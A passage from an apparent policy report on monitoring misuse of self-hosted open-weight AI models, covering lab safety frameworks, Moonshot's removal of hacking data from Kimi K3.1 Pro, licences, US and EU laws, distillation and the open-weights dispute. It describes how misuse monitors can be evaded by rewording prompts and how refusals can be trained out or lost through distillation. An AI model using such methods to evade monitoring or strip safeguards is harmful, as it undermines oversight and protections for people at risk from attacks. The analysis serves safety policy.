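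Such a duty could lead firms to move their work to where it doesn't apply. In the earlier example, the duty would cover the 24% of work at third-party hosts. If firms moved a quarter of that onto their own machines to avoid the checks, the share of work that no outside company could see would double from 6% to 12%. The other 18% would gain checks that most of it lacks today, so the duty might still be worthwhile, particularly because self-hosting is expensive. Firms could also avoid the duty by using hosts in countries that don't impose it.

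Another approach is to look for patterns of misuse without exposing the text. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will do this for Claude customers, but the method doesn't require Claude. A self-hosting firm could also let outside software search the logs in its own storage. It would probably not want that software to come from a lab it had left because of competition.

That would still leave each firm's records separate, but a technique Google uses could help connect them. For a version of Gemini 4 labelled "Cyber Permissive", Google turns prompts and responses into "anonymized shingles" and analyses those for patterns of use. It doesn't explain its method, but a shingle is usually a short run of consecutive words, which software converts into a code. Two texts that share many codes are likely to be similar, so software can find likely matches without anyone reading the texts.

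If two prompts each produce 40 codes and share 30 of them, there are 50 different codes between them, so their similarity is 30/50, or 60%. If six coding firms each sent the codes for their flagged requests to a shared service, it could detect that one attacker was using the same script on all of them, without needing the firms' source code, their customers' names or their instructions to the model.

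An attacker could defeat this by having an AI model reword every prompt. The codes also don't fully protect privacy, because anyone who knows the conversion method can guess a phrase, compute its code and check for a match. Sharing codes only for flagged requests would limit exposure, but then the service would depend on each firm's classifier.

Firms would also have to join a shared monitoring service. Large banks have good reasons to, since they already watch for misconduct by their own staff and would suffer directly from stolen credentials. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks, helped Anthropic design its system, and a similar body could run a shared service for firms that host their own models. A small start-up has less to lose from misuse that harms strangers, and is unlikely to pay for monitoring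 unless customers, an insurer or the law requires it.

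## Do safety policies and laws reach models that others run?

Besides monitoring, labs try to keep their models safe by testing them, choosing what they learn and training them to refuse dangerous requests. These other measures still protect people when a firm runs an open-weight model itself, if the developer took them and nobody has undone them. The main laws on frontier AI bind the company that trained a model and give few duties to a firm that only runs one.

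### Before and after release

| Measure | When it acts | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Before release | The results hold for the original model, but not for versions that others retrain |
| Leaving out dangerous training data | Before release | The gap remains until someone trains the model on the missing material |
| Training the model to refuse | Before release | Refusals remain until someone trains them out |
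| Access limits | After release | Anyone with a copy can use it |
| Monitoring | After release | Only the firm or its host can do it |
| Updates | After release | The firm decides whether to install them |
| Withdrawal | After release | The developer can stop offering the model, but existing copies keep working |

The labs' own frameworks rely heavily on the last four. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; July version, still current on 2 December) is a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. It covers, among other things, models that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, and a continuing search for ways around the safeguards. These measures all require Anthropic, or a cloud company working with it, to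 handle the requests.

An early plan for these safeguards, still on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. A request to a self-hosted model passes through none of these unless the firm running the model builds its own.

Anthropic's policy also asks developers to protect their weights from theft. A developer that publishes its weights has given up that protection, so it could meet the policy's standard only by showing that the model would be safe no matter who used it.

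OpenAI similarly undertakes, in its *Preparedness Framework*, not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In September 2026 it placed a model, Astra, in the top category, "Critical", for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and so needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A firm that runs its own model would have to pay for comparable checks itself, and could save money by leaving them out.

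The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate measures for protecting model weights from theft and for limiting misuse once a model is in use. The misuse measures depend largely on Google running the model.

Labs that publish weights need to test what a determined attacker could get from the download, which is more useful in their case than knowing how often the original model refuses. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to stop refusing, as an attacker might, and found that this did not reduce its abilities. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

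A lab can also decide not to release a model. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. The pause did not affect models that other developers had already published.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

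Moonshot cannot monitor private copies of its models, so it tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less useful to hackers. It announced the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during development. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept ordinary coding tasks.

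Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint. To pass, it had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice with the usual defences switched on. Constantin (2026) reports these scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

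| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Even after the removal, the released model is far better at hacking than Kimi K3, the model it replaced. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only 9.5 of the 57 points the new model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3, or about a sixth.

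An attacker with a private copy can also keep trying without a lab noticing and closing the account. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, allowing six attempts instead of three would cut the failure rate from 19% to about 4% (0.19²). That would beat the unrestricted version's result from three attempts. The real gain would be smaller, because a model that has failed a task three times will probably fail it again.

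Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open release from going beyond what attackers could already do. According to Maier, Moonshot says that closed models released three or more months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also expects the open weights to help defenders, for instance when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. Removing the data may have achieved Moonshot's aim, but it probably did little to hold back attackers, because they could use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. Removing data would achieve more if all the leading open-weight developers did it.

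Someone with enough chips could also train the released model on the missing material. That would be expensive for a model with nearly three trillion parameters, but one group could do it and share the result with everyone.

Refusals provide even less protection. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. K3 was limited mainly by its hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

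That limit may not last long. The British institute estimates that open models now match the hacking skill closed models had four to seven months earlier, The Decoder reports. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

### Licence restrictions

A developer can use its licence to forbid certain uses of a downloaded model. Meta's Llama licences, for example, include a policy that bans using the models to create malware or illegal weapons.

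Kimi K3's licence has no such list. Moonshot AI requires users to obey the law, and its other conditions are mainly commercial. One requires companies that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement if their annual revenue is above $20 million. Another requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or certified partners.

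Harvey built Tenet on Kimi K3, but its legal assistant probably doesn't need a separate agreement, because the licence doesn't count a product as a service if the model is only embedded in specific features. Harvey's revenue is over $350 million a year, or about $29 million a month, so it would have to display Kimi K3's name if its main product used Tenet. The exception is if Harvey got Kimi K3 through a certified partner.

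A developer would have to learn that a firm running its model privately had broken a ban on harmful uses before it could enforce the ban. Cursor's users found traces of Kimi in Composer 2 because the product was public. If a firm used the model only in an internal tool, the developer would probably need a tip from an employee, a police investigation or documents from another lawsuit to find out.

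If a firm breaks a model's licence, the developer could end the licence and sue for breach of contract, or for copyright infringement if the firm kept using the weights. The copyright claim would be uncertain, because a computer produces the weights during training and they may not qualify for protection. A court could order the firm to stop and to pay damages. That threat would matter much more to an established company than to an anonymous hacker in another country.

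Developers have more power over third-party hosts. Interconnected points out that almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed Moonshot's $20 million threshold, so they have to negotiate agreements with Moonshot. Moonshot could use those agreements to require checks for misuse, as Anthropic does with Amazon. The published licence doesn't require these checks, though a private agreement might.

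### Who the laws bind

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

The law largely lets developers choose their own safeguards. An open-weight developer could comply with a framework that relies on testing before release and includes no monitoring of use. Incident reporting works less well for open models, because a developer can report only the incidents it hears about.

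New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer tested its model properly, but not how other people use the copies they run.

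The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

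| Law | Company that trained the model | Firm that modifies it | Firm that only runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Covered only if its own training passes the threshold | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered above $500 million in revenue | Probably as in California | Not covered |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers covered | Probably as in California | Probably not covered |
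| EU AI Act | Covered, with more duties for systemic risk | Covered if it uses more than about a third of the original computing power | No duties as a model developer, but other rules for some uses |

The one-third test comes from guidelines that the Commission published in 2025. Under this test, Cursor would count as the provider of a new model in the EU and Harvey would not. Cursor used about three times as much computing power to train Composer 2 as Moonshot had used for the Kimi base.

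Harvey trained Tenet on about 150 chips for two months, or roughly 5.2 million seconds. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the total would be about 8 × 10^23 operations. That is less than 1% of California's threshold. It is also below one third of 10^25, the figure the Commission substitutes when a firm can't find out how much computing power went into a systemic-risk model. Harvey therefore probably wouldn't become a model developer under either law.

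These thresholds are based on training, not on the number of people who use a product. A start-up with a million users that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it unchanged has no duty under these laws to look for misuse. It still has to obey ordinary laws, such as those on privacy and fraud, and the EU Act has separate rules for uses such as hiring. An application firm that moves from Claude to a self-hosted model therefore loses Anthropic's monitoring and takes on no legal duty to replace it.

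### Open and foreign developers

California's law doesn't exempt open-weight models. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so the developer's duties apply when it publishes the weights.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of its documentation rules, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model also does not qualify if its licence requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Kimi K3's licence would probably disqualify it, so Moonshot could not rely on the exemption even if K3 fell below the systemic-risk threshold.

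Laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but might struggle to collect it from a company with no American assets. The EU requires foreign developers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative in the EU. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model's withdrawal from the European market. Such an order could stop hosts from selling the model, but it couldn't stop a European firm from secretly running a copy it had already downloaded.

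Under the Commission's guidelines, if a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, any firm that builds the model into a product and sells it there would have to meet the model developer's obligations. This gives European application firms a reason to check a model's licence before they switch to it from a lab's hosted model.

### Copying abilities without safeguards

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often distill their own models, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version. Labs object when a competitor does it without permission, partly because they fear the copy will gain the original's abilities but not its safeguards. Anthropic raised this concern when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude.

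A developer that copies a lab's model by training on its answers chooses which questions to ask. If it collects thousands of good answers about programming, few will contain refusals, so a model trained on them learns to program but learns little about what to refuse. The lab's classifiers and account checks are separate from the model, so they don't carry over. The developer could add its own safeguards, but nothing in the copying process requires it to.

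CAISI's results for Kimi K3 are consistent with this concern, but they don't show that distillation was the cause. Moonshot chose how to train K3 and could have made it refuse more often.

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, modelled the economics. In their model, the quality of a copy trained on n units of the original's output is

quality = q_max − k / n^t

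Here q_max is the best quality a copy can reach, k measures how much quality it loses from limited data, and t is how fast it learns. If q_max is 0.9, k is 0.4 and t is 0.5, quality is 0.5 with one unit of data, 0.86 with 100 and 0.896 with 10,000. The first 100 units provide about 90% of the possible improvement, so a lab that detects the copying late has prevented very little.

Sen and colleagues found that a large enough penalty can completely deter copying if the lab can detect it. But this may harm users, because without a cheaper competitor the lab can charge monopoly prices. If detection is unreliable, the lab could instead compete with the copier by releasing a cheaper distilled version of its own model.

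Labs keep some control over open-weight models distilled from their own, because a developer that buys a lab's answers as training data has to send its requests through that lab's servers. The lab loses this control once the developer has trained its model and published the weights. Distillation can also weaken laws based on computing power, since a developer may reach a given level of ability with fewer operations and stay below the legal threshold.

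### The dispute over open weights

The argument became public in July 2026, after Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation. There were also reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

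On 24 July a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against restrictions on open weights. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they say defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers can find problems a single company would miss. They also want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

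PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July, and a later version lists more than 200. They include hosts such as Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten, which earn money by running open models, and Notion, Cognition and Rogo, which sell products built on AI. OpenAI and Google also signed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

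One critic quoted by The Next Web said the reason was that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, wrote that the absence of some names was more interesting than the list of signatories.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He denied that Anthropic wanted a ban and said he agreed with much of the letter. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not that government published them. He also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks, and thought open models might be riskier because they are hard to monitor and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

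Amodei said that banning American businesses from using these models would not reduce that risk, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This supports the view that most firms leaving the labs are not dangerous themselves, though some of their customers may be.

He also rejected the assumption that wider access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. The letter's argument is stronger for software, where a defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw before an attack, though many organisations are slow to install fixes.

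Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since cheap open models take business from Claude. Two measures Amodei supports, tighter limits on selling chips to China and action against large-scale distillation, would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. But OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models, and they signed the letter, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain Anthropic's position. Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Both sides' motives are a reason to examine their claims carefully, but they don't affect whether a developer can recall a published file.

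A ban on Chinese models would affect application firms directly, since Menlo's figures suggest that most American spending on open models goes to Chinese ones. Some firms would switch to American open models. Others would return to the labs, which would restore some monitoring, but criminals could still download the Chinese models.

Amodei instead proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. For open-weight models, this is a regulator's last chance to prevent a dangerous release. The tests would have to include versions trained not to refuse requests, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did, because users can remove the safeguards. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation. He thinks China may cooperate on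 testing for biological weapons risks, because it also has reason to fear such weapons.
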